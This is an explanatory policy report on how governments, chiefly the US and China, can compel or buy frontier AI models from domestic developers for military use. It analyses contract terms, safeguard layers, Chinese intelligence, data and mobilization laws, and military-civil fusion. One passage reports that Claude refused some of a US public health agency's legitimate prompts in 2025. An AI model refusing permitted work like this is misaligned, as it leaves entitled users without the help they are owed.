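# How governments can obtain AI models from their own developers for defense work: legal compulsion and military-civil fusion

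## What a government can ask of an AI developer, and how it can get it

Private companies build most of the leading artificial intelligence (AI) models, so a government that wants one for its armed forces usually has to get it from a company. It can buy the model like other supplies. Many states can also order a firm to deliver goods, oblige it to help the security services, take its property with compensation, or threaten its business until it complies. Lawmakers wrote most of these powers with factories, telephone networks and vehicles in mind, and the powers do not fit AI models well. A model is a file of learned numbers, called weights, that costs little to copy but a lot to run, and its developer can use training to shape what it will and will not do.

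Suppose a defense ministry wants to use the best model made by a company in its own country to read intelligence, plan supplies and design weapons. The company would welcome the contract, but its terms of use forbid weapons work.

The *Usage Policy* of Anthropic, the US developer of the Claude models, bars customers from designing, producing or testing weapons, with a separate entry for biological, chemical, radiological and nuclear ones. The company may agree to looser terms with a government, within limits. *Exceptions to our Usage Policy* (2026) gives foreign intelligence analysis as an example of what selected agencies may do, but keeps the ban on designing or using weapons. Axios reported in *Pentagon threatens to cut off Anthropic in AI safeguards dispute* (2026) that the US Defense Department was pressing four leading developers to allow use of their models for "all lawful purposes",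 including weapons development.

### What stands between the ministry and the model

The company can limit the ministry's use of a model in three ways, and a demand that removes one limit may leave the others in place. It can train the model to refuse some requests, and these safeguards are part of the weights, so they go with the model file when it is copied. It can run separate software that screens requests and answers and blocks some of them. It can also set a usage policy, which is a set of contractual rules on what customers may do. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California described these layers for Claude in its *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), which ruled on Anthropic's dispute with the Pentagon. The court found that the policy for military work was "a purely contractual limit", which Anthropic had no technical means to enforce.

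How well a developer can enforce its own rules depends on who controls the computers running the model. Most customers have hosted access, which means they send requests to a model on computers controlled by the developer or its cloud partner. Lawfare noted in an analysis of export controls that the weights of a model hosted this way never leave the developer's servers. The developer can watch for breaches and cut a customer off, and Anthropic's public policy reserves the right to do both. At the other extreme, the developer of an open-weight model publishes the weights for anyone to download, so the ministry has nothing left to demand except help and later versions.

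Military deployments fall in the middle, and two US companies have described very different arrangements with the Pentagon. OpenAI wrote in *Our agreement with the Department of War* (2026) that it would serve the Pentagon only from the cloud, run and update its own screening software, and keep security-cleared staff involved. It expected to be able to verify for itself that the Pentagon respected its limits, and to end the contract if the Pentagon did not. OpenAI wrote this account to defend a controversial deal.

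Anthropic could monitor much less. It hands the model to the department or to a main contractor, and after that, according to the evidence before the California court, it cannot see prompts, change the model or shut it down. A monitoring tool on the government version gives each prompt a risk score, but Anthropic cannot read the scores and the tool cannot block anything. Anthropic had an interest in stressing its lack of control, since officials had accused it of keeping a back door, but the government had strong reason to dispute this evidence and offered nothing against it. A company can therefore lose the ability to monitor its model while still owning it, and an outsider can learn little from the word "hosted" in a contract without knowing whose staff run the machines.

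### The four demands

The mildest demand is for priority access, which gives the ministry the same service as other customers, on the same terms, but ahead of them. Alan Rozenshtein, a law professor at the University of Minnesota, calls this queue-jumping, a term he uses for the most ordinary of the US compulsion powers (Rozenshtein 2026, *What the Defense Production Act Can and Can’t Do to Anthropic*). Priority access is useful in a crisis or when computing power is scarce. The ministry still relies on the company for machines, new versions and the engineers who keep the service running, and the company can monitor and stop the ministry's use as much as before. Priority access doesn't help with weapons work, because the company's ban on it still applies.

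The ministry may therefore ask for the same model without usage restrictions, typically through a contract term that permits any lawful use. This term lets the ministry ask the model about weapons, but a model can still refuse to answer a legitimate customer with a valid contract. In 2025 the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, the federal public health agency, was using the ordinary commercial version of Claude, and the model refused some of the agency's prompts. Nobody had meant to exclude the agency, and Anthropic worked with it and with outside partners to solve the problem.

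The General Services Administration (GSA), which buys for much of the US federal government, tried to write this distinction into a draft contract clause published in March 2026. Under GSA's *Basic Safeguarding of Artificial Intelligence Systems* (2026), an AI system could not refuse a task because of the vendor's "discretionary policies", but the vendor would not have to retrain the model or alter its weights. The law firm Ward & Berry objected, in *Navigating the GSA’s Proposed AI Procurement Clause*, that developers build safety mechanisms into models during training and that these are difficult to separate out cleanly. If so, some vendors could comply only by retraining their models, which the draft did not require. GSA revised the clause substantially after industry protests, as Crowell & Moring's *GSA Issues Proposed AI Contract Clause, Seeks Feedback* (2026) explains, so the March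 text is evidence of what officials wanted but not of what any vendor accepted.

Screening software is easier to loosen than training, and companies have reportedly agreed to different terms for it. According to Axios' *Congress stalls on military AI as Google and the Pentagon strike deal* (2026), citing The Information, Google agreed to adjust its safety settings at the government's request, while OpenAI says it keeps "full discretion" over its own. Both companies had accepted "all lawful" use. A ministry that secures such a term still needs the company for computing power, updates and engineers, and may need its consent again each time a filter gets in the way. The company may be able to see a given use if it runs the machines, but it has given up its contractual ground for objecting.

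A copy of the weights gives the ministry much more control. It can run the model on its own computers, cut off from outside networks, and alter it without telling anyone. The company cannot see or stop a given use. If the contract still bans weapons work, the company has no way to check that the ministry complies.

A ministry that holds its own copy of a large model must find enough specialized computing power to run it, and people who can maintain it and adapt it to military systems. The copy will also fall behind the company's newer models. The California court accepted that a deployed Claude model is static. It does not degrade on its own, but nobody can update it like conventional software, and improving it means training a new model to replace it. A subscriber is better placed to get newer models. GSA's March draft asked vendors to make reasonable efforts to give agencies thirty days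 with a major new version before withdrawing the old one. A ministry with only a single copy needs a new contract or a new order to get the successor.

The most intrusive demand is for a model retrained without safeguards. A senior US defense official described something close to this in February 2026, telling Axios that the idea was to force Anthropic to adapt its model to the Pentagon's needs without any safeguards (Axios' *Hegseth gives Anthropic until Friday to back down on AI safeguards*). The ministry would get a model that no longer refuses weapons questions. It would also need more from the company than under any other demand, above all the time of engineers who know how the model was originally trained. An order can make unwilling engineers do the work, but officials without comparable expertise would struggle to judge whether the engineers could have made a better model.

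A government that wants a model with fewer safeguards may be able to ask for a version that already exists instead of asking a company to build one. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), tests AI models. NIST stated in *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing* that developers frequently give CAISI models with "reduced or removed safeguards". However, companies supply these versions voluntarily and for evaluation, and NIST does not specify whether they lack trained-in refusals or only the screening software around the model. A version good enough for testers may also fall short of what a ministry needs every day.

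Whether the company could see how a retrained model is used again depends on who runs it. In every case, retraining removes the one safeguard that worked without anyone watching. Each of the four demands intrudes more deeply on the company than the last, but a ministry does not have to make them in order. A ministry with the weights and capable engineers of its own could attempt the retraining itself, and would then not need to make the fourth demand.

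### The five routes

A ministry needs no special power to buy from a developer, and the two can agree on any of the four demands. The reported Google terms suggest that a ministry can use money and negotiation to influence technical safeguards as well as contract language. The limits are those the company insists on and the ministry accepts.

Compelled supply is a legal order to sell or deliver a product or service to the government. It works best for things the company already makes. Rozenshtein argues that the US government's position weakens as its demand moves away from priority for an existing product. There is also a practical reason, which applies outside the US too: an official can check the delivery of a known service far more easily than the quality of a new one.

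Compelled assistance is a legal order to help an intelligence, police or security body, often in secret. Foreign governments most often cite China's National Intelligence Law. With such an order, the state seeks the company's cooperation, which can mean work the company has never done for anyone. In 2015 and 2016, the FBI asked US courts to make Apple write custom software to unlock iPhones. Rozenshtein recounts that a magistrate judge in New York refused one of these requests. A developer ordered to make its own model stop refusing requests would be in much the same position as Apple.

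In a requisition, the state takes private property, or uses it for a time, and normally pays compensation. Officials could take weights and data centers, but they could not take a future model or the knowledge of the people who trained the current one. A requisition therefore suits the third demand well and the fourth badly.

A government can pressure a developer without issuing an order, by threatening it with the loss of business or a licence and waiting for it to agree. In February 2026, for example, the US defense secretary warned Anthropic that it faced either exclusion or a compulsion order. Export controls are another way to apply pressure. Lawfare observed that a control on the weights of a hosted model would hardly affect ordinary users, but would deny access to the developer's employees who are neither citizens nor permanent residents. Those employees might include researchers the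 developer needed to fix the problem that worried the government.

A state can put more pressure on a developer if it has an alternative. A defense official told Axios before the February meeting that officials were still talking to Anthropic only because "we need them and we need them now". Scientific American's *How exactly does the Pentagon evict Claude?* estimated that one model could replace another on a classified network within minutes, but that retraining the people who had come to rely on Claude would take much longer. A ministry with several good suppliers can threaten one of them with little risk to itself, but if it has only one, it hurts itself by carrying out the threat.

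### Five questions for every country

The same five questions make it possible to compare countries whose laws have little in common.

1. What exactly does the state demand? "Access to the model" can mean any of the four demands, and the legal answer may turn on the description. Over the second demand, in Rozenshtein's analysis, a government would call the model without restrictions the same product on new terms, while the developer would call it a product that it offers to nobody.
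2. Which law allows the demand, and who may invoke it? A power that belongs to a president, a court or an intelligence service is not automatically open to a defense ministry.
3. What conditions must the state meet? It may have to declare an emergency, show that it needs the model, or try to buy it first. Some powers also lapse unless the legislature renews them.
4. Can the company refuse, go to court, claim payment or speak publicly? These rights do not always come together. A company may have a good claim to compensation and still have no right to tell anyone about the order.
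5. What evidence shows that the state has used the power? Published orders, court files, procurement notices, company reports and officials' statements all count, though not equally. A contract notice proves that a ministry bought something, but it may leave open which demand the company met.

Analyses most often go wrong on the last question, because it is easy to confuse a power on paper, a threat to use it and its actual use. A statute shows what officials could try, but not whether they have tried it or whether a court would let them. James Baker, a former chief judge of the US Court of Appeals for the Armed Forces whose work Rozenshtein discusses, found that the government had barely used one US power over private industry since the Korean War, despite its very broad wording.

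A threat is stronger evidence, at least of what the state wants, but officials may be bluffing or may doubt their own legal position. A threat can also succeed without leaving much of a record. Baker argues that merely having a power available can be enough for a government to get a result through consultation. Rozenshtein applied this to the Pentagon, which in his view did not need to win in court so long as its threat was credible. If a company gives in, it signs a contract that looks like any other purchase in the records. Distinguishing a coerced contract from a voluntary one requires outside evidence, such as correspondence, testimony or a public dispute.

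When a government uses the power, there should be an order, and perhaps a payment or a lawsuit. The absence of any known order is fair evidence that the government has not issued one if companies are free to sue and talk to the press, but very weak evidence if the law binds them to secrecy.

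## Reading China's laws on compulsory assistance

China's National Intelligence Law obliges citizens and organizations, including companies, to help the intelligence services and keep the services' secrets, and it sets penalties for obstruction and leaks. Lawyers have argued since 2017 over how much the law adds to the power that the Communist Party and the government already had over Chinese companies. Chinese laws on cybersecurity, data, defense and mobilization also let the state call on private companies, and some demands involving an AI model fit these laws better than the intelligence law.

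### What the intelligence law requires

The Standing Committee of the National People's Congress, China's legislature, adopted the law in June 2017 and amended it in April 2018. The amendment kept the main powers. China Justice Observer (2020), a legal information site, lists the 2018 version as valid, still with 32 articles, and its summary includes the power to require assistance.

Article 5 of the National People's Congress' *National Intelligence Law of the People's Republic of China* (2017) gives the law's powers to the state security organs, the intelligence branches of the police, and military intelligence. Other state bodies must work closely with these agencies but do not gain the same powers. An intelligence officer of the People's Liberation Army (PLA), China's armed forces, could therefore invoke the law against a developer. As the law is worded, a PLA purchasing office or a state-owned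 weapons maker could not, although it might persuade an intelligence agency to ask on its behalf.

Article 7 of China's National Intelligence Law obliges every organization and citizen to support, assist and cooperate with intelligence work in accordance with the law, and to keep any intelligence secrets they learn. Article 14 lets an intelligence agency call on a particular company for "necessary" support, assistance and cooperation. Translations differ on how forceful this call is. *Beijing's New National Intelligence Law* (Tanner, 2017) uses "demand", and China Justice Observer uses "require". The US Federal Communications Commission's 2020 ruling on the Chinese equipment maker Huawei, *Protecting Against National Security Threats to the Communications Supply Chain*, uses the softer "request". The Chinese verb, *yaoqiu*, can mean any of the three, so an argument that depends on one English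 word is weak.

The law does not define intelligence work. Article 2 ties it to the "overall national security concept", a doctrine that President Xi Jinping set out in 2014, and Tanner concluded that almost any military, economic, technological or cultural matter could therefore count. But this breadth applies more to the subjects intelligence can cover than to the activities that count as intelligence work. Article 2 describes intelligence as reference material for major national decisions and as support for preventing dangers to the state. A developer that helps an agency sort intercepted messages with its model is clearly assisting intelligence work, but one that helps engineers design a missile is not, even though missiles bear on national security.

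Article 16 allows officers with the required documents to enter restricted places, question people, and examine or retrieve files, materials and items. Article 17 allows them to use or requisition an organization's vehicles, communications tools, sites and buildings, and to set up their own equipment there if necessary. They must return or restore the property promptly after the task, pay the prescribed fees and compensate the owner for losses.

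Neither Article 16 nor Article 17 mentions software. Model weights could count as "materials" under Article 16. They fit poorly under Article 17, which lists physical things and requires officers to return them, because returning a file means little if officers can keep a copy. Article 17 might be more useful for temporarily taking over a data center, as a site or building.

The agencies can also get help by agreement, since Article 12 lets them form cooperative relations with individuals and organizations and entrust work to them. A developer's work with an intelligence agency may therefore be voluntary, and does not by itself prove that anyone invoked Article 14.

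The penalty for refusing to help is uncertain. Article 28 covers anyone who obstructs intelligence work in violation of the law. The intelligence agency can recommend that the person's employer take action against them, or the security organs can issue a warning or detain the person for up to fifteen days. If the obstruction amounts to a crime, the person is prosecuted. These penalties apply mainly to individuals, and the article sets no fine for companies. Tanner noted that the law does not define obstruction or distinguish it from failing to help. An executive who declines a request or stalls therefore cannot tell from the text whether that is an offense.

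Article 29 sets similar penalties for leaking state secrets connected with intelligence work. If the request is secret, an executive who tells a journalist about it faces the same possible detention as one who blocks it.

Companies have some protections on paper. Article 8 requires the agencies to respect human rights and the legitimate interests of individuals and organizations. Article 19 bars them from exceeding their powers or disclosing trade secrets, and Article 25 provides compensation, under state rules, for property losses caused by helping. None of these articles specifies which requests a company may refuse.

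Article 27 gives everyone a right to report abuses, and the authority that receives a report must investigate it and inform the person who made it. One English version translates this as a right to "sue", but the rest of the article describes a complaint to an authority, with no judge involved. In Tanner's reading, companies might be able to complain only to the agencies themselves, and the law contains no procedure for suspending an improper demand while a complaint is pending.

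### The dispute over its reach

Tanner, a political scientist who has written widely on Chinese policing and internal security, saw the law as a shift from defense to offense. The Counterespionage Law of 2014 had required citizens and organizations to prevent and stop spying against China, while the new law required them to help China's own agencies gather intelligence. He pointed out that officials could already enter premises, inspect records and commandeer equipment under earlier laws. But he worried that the new law imposed a duty to help without stating any right to refuse. He compared it with China's Criminal Procedure Law, which obliges people to answer investigators truthfully and gives them no right to silence, and left open whether intelligence officers could now rely on the same rule.

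In June 2020 the US Federal Communications Commission (FCC) barred US carriers from spending certain federal subsidies on Huawei equipment, partly because of China's intelligence law. It found no apparent limit on the kind of help the state could demand under Article 7 of that law. It also accepted the executive branch's view that Chinese law "provides no ability, check, or balance" for a company that wants to refuse. However, the FCC was assessing a risk to American networks and did not need to settle what Chinese law means. It held that the legal risk supported its decision even if a more benign reading was possible. A bulletin from the US National Counterintelligence and Security Center (NCSC 2023) warns more guardedly that Chinese laws "may" compel Chinese nationals working for US firms in China to assist in intelligence work.

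Chinese officials and scholars have answered in two ways. Gu Bin of Beijing Foreign Studies University argued that foreigners often misunderstand Article 7. *The Real Danger of China's National Intelligence Law* (The Diplomat, 2019) criticized his defense of the law. According to the Financial Times, Zhang Yesui, a vice-minister of foreign affairs, accepted that organizations and citizens must assist national intelligence work, but said that China asks its companies to obey local law when they operate abroad. His statement might reassure a foreign customer of Huawei, but it does not help a developer in Beijing or Hangzhou, where the local law is Chinese law.

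Huawei made the most detailed legal case for a narrow reading. It commissioned a 37-page opinion, dated May 2018, from the Beijing law firm Zhong Lun and filed it with the FCC. Two of the firm's lawyers argued that the Chinese authorities could not compel Huawei to install back doors, eavesdropping facilities or spyware in equipment it made or sold. Huawei then hired the London firm Clifford Chance to review the opinion. Clifford Chance did not publish its review, but Wccftech's *US Legal Expert* reports that Donald Clarke, a law professor at George Washington University, read the review and found it broadly agreed with Zhong Lun.

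Sinopsis' *Lawfare by proxy* questioned how independent this advice was. Zhong Lun's founding and managing partner was also a deputy Party secretary, and Clifford Chance's review carried a disclaimer that it should not be treated as a legal opinion on Chinese law. The disclaimer is more damaging, because Huawei had publicized the review as an independent legal opinion. The partner's Party post is a reason to be cautious about the firm's motives, but it does not show that the firm's reading of the law is wrong.

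Clarke analyzed the declaration's reading of Chinese law over more than ten pages and found it unconvincing. *Huawei - Taking a Fall, Hoping for a Call* quotes his reply and includes the objection that Chinese law does not address what provincial and local governments might demand from a company. More broadly, Clarke called China "a Leninist state that does not recognize any limits to government power" and argued that law does not constrain it, because officials can put many kinds of pressure on a company besides prosecution.

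The wording of the law gives Zhong Lun's side some support. Article 7 calls for help in accordance with the law, and Article 14 covers agencies carrying out their work according to law. A lawyer could therefore argue that an agency needs authority from another statute to make a particular demand. Article 14 also limits the help to what is necessary. The drafters also made a concession before the law passed. Tanner compared the final text with a May 2017 draft and found that they had removed "enterprises" from the list of those who must assist, leaving the broader word "organizations".

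Other parts of the text support a broader reading. Article 14 is itself a law that authorizes demands, and it refers to no other statute. The drafters included a closed list in Article 17, for property that officers may requisition, but not in Article 14. The deletion of "enterprises" would help a company only if a company were not an organization, and neither Zhang's statement nor ordinary usage supports that. Huawei's lawyers could show that no article expressly requires a back door, but they could not cite an article that rules one out.

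The FCC made a similar point about vagueness, which it saw as a source of state power. But a vague provision is also poor evidence of any specific duty. Article 14 does not establish whether a developer must retrain a model or may refuse.

Jeremy Daum, a US lawyer who founded the translation site China Law Translate, draws a different conclusion from this vagueness. He thinks the law adds little to the power that the party-state (the Party and the government it directs) already had. He does not share Huawei's optimism about refusal, but he doubts that the statute is what makes refusal difficult.

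Much of the evidence supports him. *China's intelligence law and the country's future intelligence competitions*, published by Canada's intelligence service, treats the law as putting existing practice into statute. The FCC itself quoted a consultancy's finding that the law had "entrenched the already unwritten understanding" that companies comply with government orders in intelligence matters. According to China Justice Observer's summary, China's National Security Law of 2015 already required citizens and organizations to give necessary support and assistance to state security organs, police and "relevant military organs". That list is wider than the intelligence law's because it is not limited to military bodies that do intelligence work.

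Daum and Tanner therefore disagree less than they first appear to. Both arguments imply that a Chinese developer is unlikely to be able to resist a determined agency. They differ over how much of this the 2017 law explains, and Daum is more convincing on that point, although the law did add penalties for obstruction and an express power to request help. Article 7 provides a legal basis for an intelligence agency's demand, but predicting whether the demand would succeed also requires looking at pressures outside the statute, such as party committees, state shareholdings and limits on travel.

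A foreign company can sometimes escape these pressures by leaving China. The FCC cited Google, which closed its Chinese search engine after facing pressure to censor results, but thought a company headquartered in China probably could not do the same.

Chinese intelligence services may also not need to pressure a company's leaders. According to a 2012 US congressional report cited by the FCC, they "need only recruit working-level technicians or managers" to get what they want. The warning was about telephone networks, and the report did not show that this had happened at Huawei. It applies more strongly to AI, since one engineer with the right access might be able to copy a model's weights. Retraining a large model is much harder to do without management's knowledge, because it takes a team and a great deal of computing power.

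### Technical support and data requests

Article 30 of the Cybersecurity Law imposes a more specific duty. It requires network operators to give technical support and assistance to police and national security agencies that are lawfully safeguarding national security or investigating crimes (CSET, *Cybersecurity Law of the People's Republic of China*, 2026, a translation from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology). Article 76 defines network operators as network owners, network managers and network service providers. A developer that offers its model online almost certainly qualifies. A research laboratory that trains models but does not offer them to anyone might still qualify as the owner of its own internal network.

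"Technical support" describes an engineer's work more closely than the intelligence law's general terms do. It could plausibly include running a model for investigators, searching logs or adjusting a filter. But Article 30 does not mention the PLA or the defense ministry. Article 79 leaves the protection of military networks to the Central Military Commission, which commands the PLA, but it gives the commission no right to demand help from commercial operators.

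The translated text also limits how officials may use some of the information they collect. Under Article 32, departments that obtain information while protecting cybersecurity may use it only for that purpose, and under Article 47 their staff must keep trade secrets confidential. A regulator that learned during a security inspection how a model works could not lawfully pass the details to a weapons laboratory. But Article 32 does not clearly cover help that a company gives to the police or security agencies under Article 30.

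Article 70 provides for violations of the law to be entered in public credit records in accordance with other legislation. Article 75 adds public order penalties for violations that amount to public order offenses, and prosecution for those that amount to crimes.

Legislators amended the Cybersecurity Law in October 2025, and the changes took effect on January 1, 2026. China Daily's *AI support at heart of cybersecurity revision* (2025) reported a new article on state support for basic AI research, algorithms, training data and computing power, along with heavier penalties for violations. The new article, Article 20 in CSET's translation, also calls for better ethical rules, risk monitoring and security supervision, but it does not oblige developers to give the state their models. Tanner had warned in 2017 that the law would open proprietary code and other intellectual property to officials.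 The amended text does not expressly require companies to surrender source code or model weights, so an official who wanted either would have to rely on general terms such as "technical support".

The Data Security Law, in force since September 2021, applies more directly to model weights. It defines data as any record of information in electronic or other form, and model weights easily fit that definition. Article 35 lets the police and state security organs obtain data when they need it to safeguard national security or investigate crimes. They must first go through strict approval procedures, and the organizations and individuals concerned must cooperate.

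Under Article 48 of this law, a company that refuses to cooperate with a data request faces an order to comply, a warning and a fine of RMB 50,000 to 500,000. The managers responsible can also be fined. The maximum fine for the company is roughly $74,000 at CSET's rate of about 6.8 yuan to the dollar, which is a small sum for a large developer. If such a developer complied, the likelier reasons would be its managers' personal liability and its wider dependence on the state.

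Article 35 has two drawbacks for a defense ministry that wants to use it. It names the police and state security but no military body. It also appears to be designed for requests for information, such as records about a suspect, so a company could object that it doesn't cover taking a whole commercial product. The wording is broad enough to cover a model, but whether officials read it that way is unknown.

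American and Chinese writers disagree about these data laws as sharply as they do about the intelligence law. The US Department of Homeland Security issued an advisory to businesses about them, and *Lies and Truth about Data Security* (Zuo, 2021), published by the Shanghai Institutes for International Studies, rebuts it. The dispute is mainly about foreign companies' data, so it is a poor guide to what a Chinese ministry could get from a Chinese developer.

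### Requisition and military orders

The laws that serve the PLA most directly depend on mobilization. Under the National Defense Law, revised in December 2020, the state may mobilize all or part of the country when its sovereignty, unity, territorial integrity, security or development interests are threatened. The 2020 revision added "development interests", a term that can be interpreted broadly. When mobilization requires it, the state may expropriate or requisition equipment, facilities, vehicles, premises and other property. Governments at county level and above must pay fair and reasonable compensation for direct economic losses.

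The National Defense Mobilization Law of 2010 sets out the procedure. The Standing Committee of the National People's Congress decides on mobilization, and the president issues the order. If a direct threat calls for immediate action, the State Council (China's cabinet) and the Central Military Commission can take mobilization measures before the Standing Committee decides, reporting to it at the same time. Once mobilization has begun, local governments can requisition civilian resources if the state's reserves cannot meet the need in time. A military unit states what it needs, and the local government organizes the requisition and gives the owner a receipt. The government must later return what it took, after restoring it to its original use if the military altered it, and must compensate the owner for direct losses.

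These rules suit trucks, warehouses and probably data centers. The law defines civilian resources as facilities, equipment, sites and other materials used for production, services and daily life. The Chinese word for "materials", *wuzi*, normally refers to physical goods, so the case for including model weights is weaker than under the Data Security Law. The National Defense Law's phrase "other property" is a better basis for including them. Compensation is also difficult, because a company that hands over a copy still has the original, so its direct loss may be close to nothing even if the copy would have sold for a large sum.

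The Mobilization Law also lets the state compel companies to supply military goods. After mobilization, companies assigned to produce these goods, or to expand their production, must organize research and production to meet military orders. Their suppliers must give this work priority, and the state compensates companies for direct losses. If a company refuses or deliberately delays a military order, the authorities can set a deadline, then enforce compliance and impose a fine. Because this duty includes research, it is a better basis for requiring a company to train a new military model than anything in the requisition chapter. The authorities would still have to treat a model as a military good, which the law defines as equipment and materials for military purposes.

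The offices in charge may no longer be those that the 2010 law names. In October 2021, the Standing Committee allowed temporary departures from existing rules on how the country leads and organizes mobilization while it reformed the system. Anyone assessing a particular order would need to check the arrangements in force on the date of the order and any later amendment to the two defense laws.

### Refusing in court

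Huawei told the FCC that a Chinese company could go to court if the government made excessive demands. The FCC had little confidence in this. It quoted Zhou Qiang, then China's chief justice, who had told Chinese courts to resist Western ideas such as judicial independence and the separation of powers. US officials added that a person must support the Party's leadership to become a judge, that the Party appoints and dismisses judges, and that local governments control the courts' budgets. The FCC also noted that a Chinese law expert on Huawei's side had given only his own legal perspective and had not considered political realities.

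Whether a company could challenge an order in court at all depends on the kind of order. China's Administrative Litigation Law lets companies challenge fines and requisition decisions, including decisions on compensation, and lets individuals challenge administrative detention. A developer fined under the Data Security Law could therefore go to court, in principle. But the Administrative Litigation Law excludes state acts in national defense and foreign affairs, and the Administrative Reconsideration Law, which governs appeals to a higher government office, has a matching exclusion. A challenge to a mobilization order would probably fail because of these exclusions. A suit against the PLA would probably fail too, because the Administrative Litigation Law covers administrative bodies and the PLA is not one.

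A demand under Article 14 of the intelligence law falls between these cases. State security and police agencies are administrative bodies for some purposes, but a court could treat the request as secret or as part of a criminal investigation, which judges do not review in this kind of suit. Even a company that got a hearing would usually have to comply while it waited for a ruling, because filing suit does not normally suspend an official decision.

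A company might also struggle to find a lawyer willing to take its case. Tanner pointed to 2016 rules that punish lawyers for statements or actions the authorities consider a threat to national security. He contrasted this with the US, where companies and foundations have repeatedly challenged intelligence requests and the attached secrecy orders in court.

### Matching the laws to the four demands

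A Chinese ministry that wanted a domestic model would find a different legal basis for each of the four demands, and a different obstacle.

| Demand | Closest basis in peacetime | Closest basis after mobilization | Main obstacle |
|---|---|---|---|
| Priority access | Intelligence Law, Article 14; Cybersecurity Law, Article 30 | Military orders; requisition of data centers | Peacetime powers serve intelligence and security work, not general military use |
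| Same model without usage restrictions | Intelligence Law, Article 14 | Military orders | No article deals with a developer's terms of use |
| Copy of the weights | Data Security Law, Article 35; Intelligence Law, Article 16 | Requisition of "other property" under the National Defense Law | Military bodies outside intelligence cannot make the peacetime request themselves |
| Model retrained without safeguards | Intelligence Law, Article 14; Cybersecurity Law, Article 30 | Research and production for military orders | No article clearly obliges a company to build a new model in peacetime |

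The Data Security Law is the clearest legal route to a model's weights, because its definition of data covers them and it penalizes refusal. State security or the police would have to make the request and justify it by national security or a criminal investigation. Military intelligence could instead use Article 16 of the intelligence law, though this means stretching the word "materials" slightly to include weights. Neither law plainly authorizes or forbids an agency to pass its copy of the weights to a weapons program, though the general rules on trade secrets and on staying within an agency's powers still apply. The PLA needs no legal power to get an open-weight model, since anyone can download the weights.

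Retraining is harder to fit into the law. An agency would have to argue that months of work by a company's engineers are "necessary" assistance under Article 14, or "technical support" under Article 30. The wording allows that reading, and a developer has no reliable way to get a ruling against it. But both provisions tie the work to intelligence, national security or criminal investigation. Retraining a model to help state security analyze documents would fall within them. The nearest basis for retraining one to help the PLA design weapons in peacetime is the duty under the National Security Law to support "relevant military organs", and the summary of that duty gives no procedure or price.

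This gap is unlikely to protect a developer for long if senior leaders want its model, for the reasons that Clarke and Daum give. But because of it, officials would probably try to buy the model first and invoke the statute only if that failed. A contract gives the PLA a willing supplier and avoids an argument about what the loosely worded statute covers.

There appears to be no public record of a formal order to a Chinese AI developer under any of these laws. Tanner, Clarke and the FCC were writing about telecommunications and foreign business between 2017 and 2020, so the lack of an AI case in their work is weak evidence that none exists. It is more telling that the FCC, in the part of its order that covers Chinese law, argued from the wording of the statute and Huawei's ties to the state, and cited no occasion on which an agency had used Article 7 or Article 14 against Huawei. A case could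 stay hidden for years because of the penalties for leaking intelligence secrets. It would most likely come to light through a leaked document, a former employee's testimony or a dispute over compensation.

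## Tracing how military-civil fusion brings commercial AI to the PLA

The PLA can often get a company's help through a contract, without an order. Military-civil fusion, China's policy of joining civilian and military research, industry and procurement, aims in part to bring more civilian suppliers into defense work. This matters for AI because private technology companies, rather than the state-owned arms groups, have driven most of China's progress in the field.

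### A policy under changing names

In 1978 Deng Xiaoping began encouraging state-owned arms makers to also produce civilian goods, a policy called civil-military integration. President Hu Jintao introduced the term "military-civil fusion" in 2007, according to *Pulling Back the Curtain on China's Military-Civil Fusion*, a CSET study by McFaul, Bresnick and Chou (2025). Officials now put more weight on the opposite flow, from civilian industry to the armed forces, which Chinese policy documents call "spin-on".

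Xi Jinping made military-civil fusion a national strategy and set up a central commission in 2017 to oversee it. That October, the Communist Party added the strategy to a list of priorities in its constitution. *Myths and Realities of China's Military-Civil Fusion Strategy* (2021), a paper by Elsa Kania and Lorand Laskai for the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, describes the commission as a sign of impatience. Decades of earlier reform had not ended the monopolies of state-owned groups, and the PLA kept buying from suppliers it knew, sometimes because of corruption.

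The policy has never had a firm basis in law. A statute to promote it reached the legislature's agenda in 2012, and a draft existed by the fall of 2018, but work then slowed. As of early 2021, Kania and Laskai found no law requiring companies to take part in military-civil fusion, although the general duties to assist the state still applied.

Chinese officials have used the term "military-civil fusion" less often in public in recent years. McFaul and colleagues say the reasons are unclear but the underlying goals have not changed. Asia Times suggested in June 2026 that Beijing might want to remove a source of friction with the US.

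The newest official statement of the policy is in the 15th Five-Year Plan, which covers 2026 to 2030. The Party's Central Committee adopted a proposal for the plan on October 23, 2025. The legislature then turns such a proposal into a detailed outline, according to the introduction to CSET's *Proposal of the Central Committee of the Chinese Communist Party* (2025). The government released the outline on March 13, 2026. Chapter 56, in the translation published as EUCLERA's *Outline of the 15th Five-Year Plan (2026-2030)*, covers the same subjects as military-civil fusion without using the term. Its title refers to "integrated national strategies and strategic capabilities". Xi used almost the same phrase in his report to the Party congress in October 2017, when fusion was at its most prominent, so the wording is weak evidence of a new policy.

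In Chapter 56, the government commits to aligning military and civilian planning, sharing resources, making standards compatible and improving the channel through which the armed forces adopt advanced civilian technology. Tang, in *New Five-Year Plan Could Boost PLA Combat Power*, translates that last item as "green channels" for selected technologies and notes that no earlier plan under Xi included them. He reads them as exceptional measures, which officials would hardly need if civilian firms could already reach the military through the normal route. The chapter sets tasks for officials and does not name any company.

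### From a published need to a closed network

No public document appears to trace a single model from its developer to a military user. Different sources cover different steps, and there is less evidence for the steps closest to military use.

A PLA unit that wants an AI system can publish a request for bids. The armed forces have been building public procurement platforms since 2015, so companies without military contacts can see some of what units want to buy. ETO's *The National Security Case for Limiting China's Access to Advanced U.S. Compute*, which draws on CSET research, describes requests to deploy models trained by DeepSeek, Alibaba and iFlytek, among others. The Decoder's *Thousands of procurement documents show how China's army wants to weaponize AI* lists other requests for drone swarms, robot dogs and software to support commanders' decisions.

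The PLA also seeks out technology. The Central Military Commission's science and technology arm set up a "rapid-response" group in Shenzhen to find commercial products with military uses, much as the Pentagon's Defense Innovation Unit does. The commission's equipment department ran a contest in machine reading for military intelligence, and Baidu and iFlytek helped organize it.

A company that wants to bid may first need licenses and a secrecy clearance. Work on advanced weapons requires a Weapons and Equipment Research and Production Certificate, which only about 1,000 private firms held in 2016. That figure understates participation because many military suppliers don't need the certificate. According to Kania and Laskai, the licensing process can take years and cost up to 1 million yuan. Some private AI firms complete this process. MizarVision, which uses AI to track US forces from satellite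 images and other open sources, holds the certifications required of military suppliers, according to The Free Press Journal's *End Of Stealth?*, which relays a Washington Post report.

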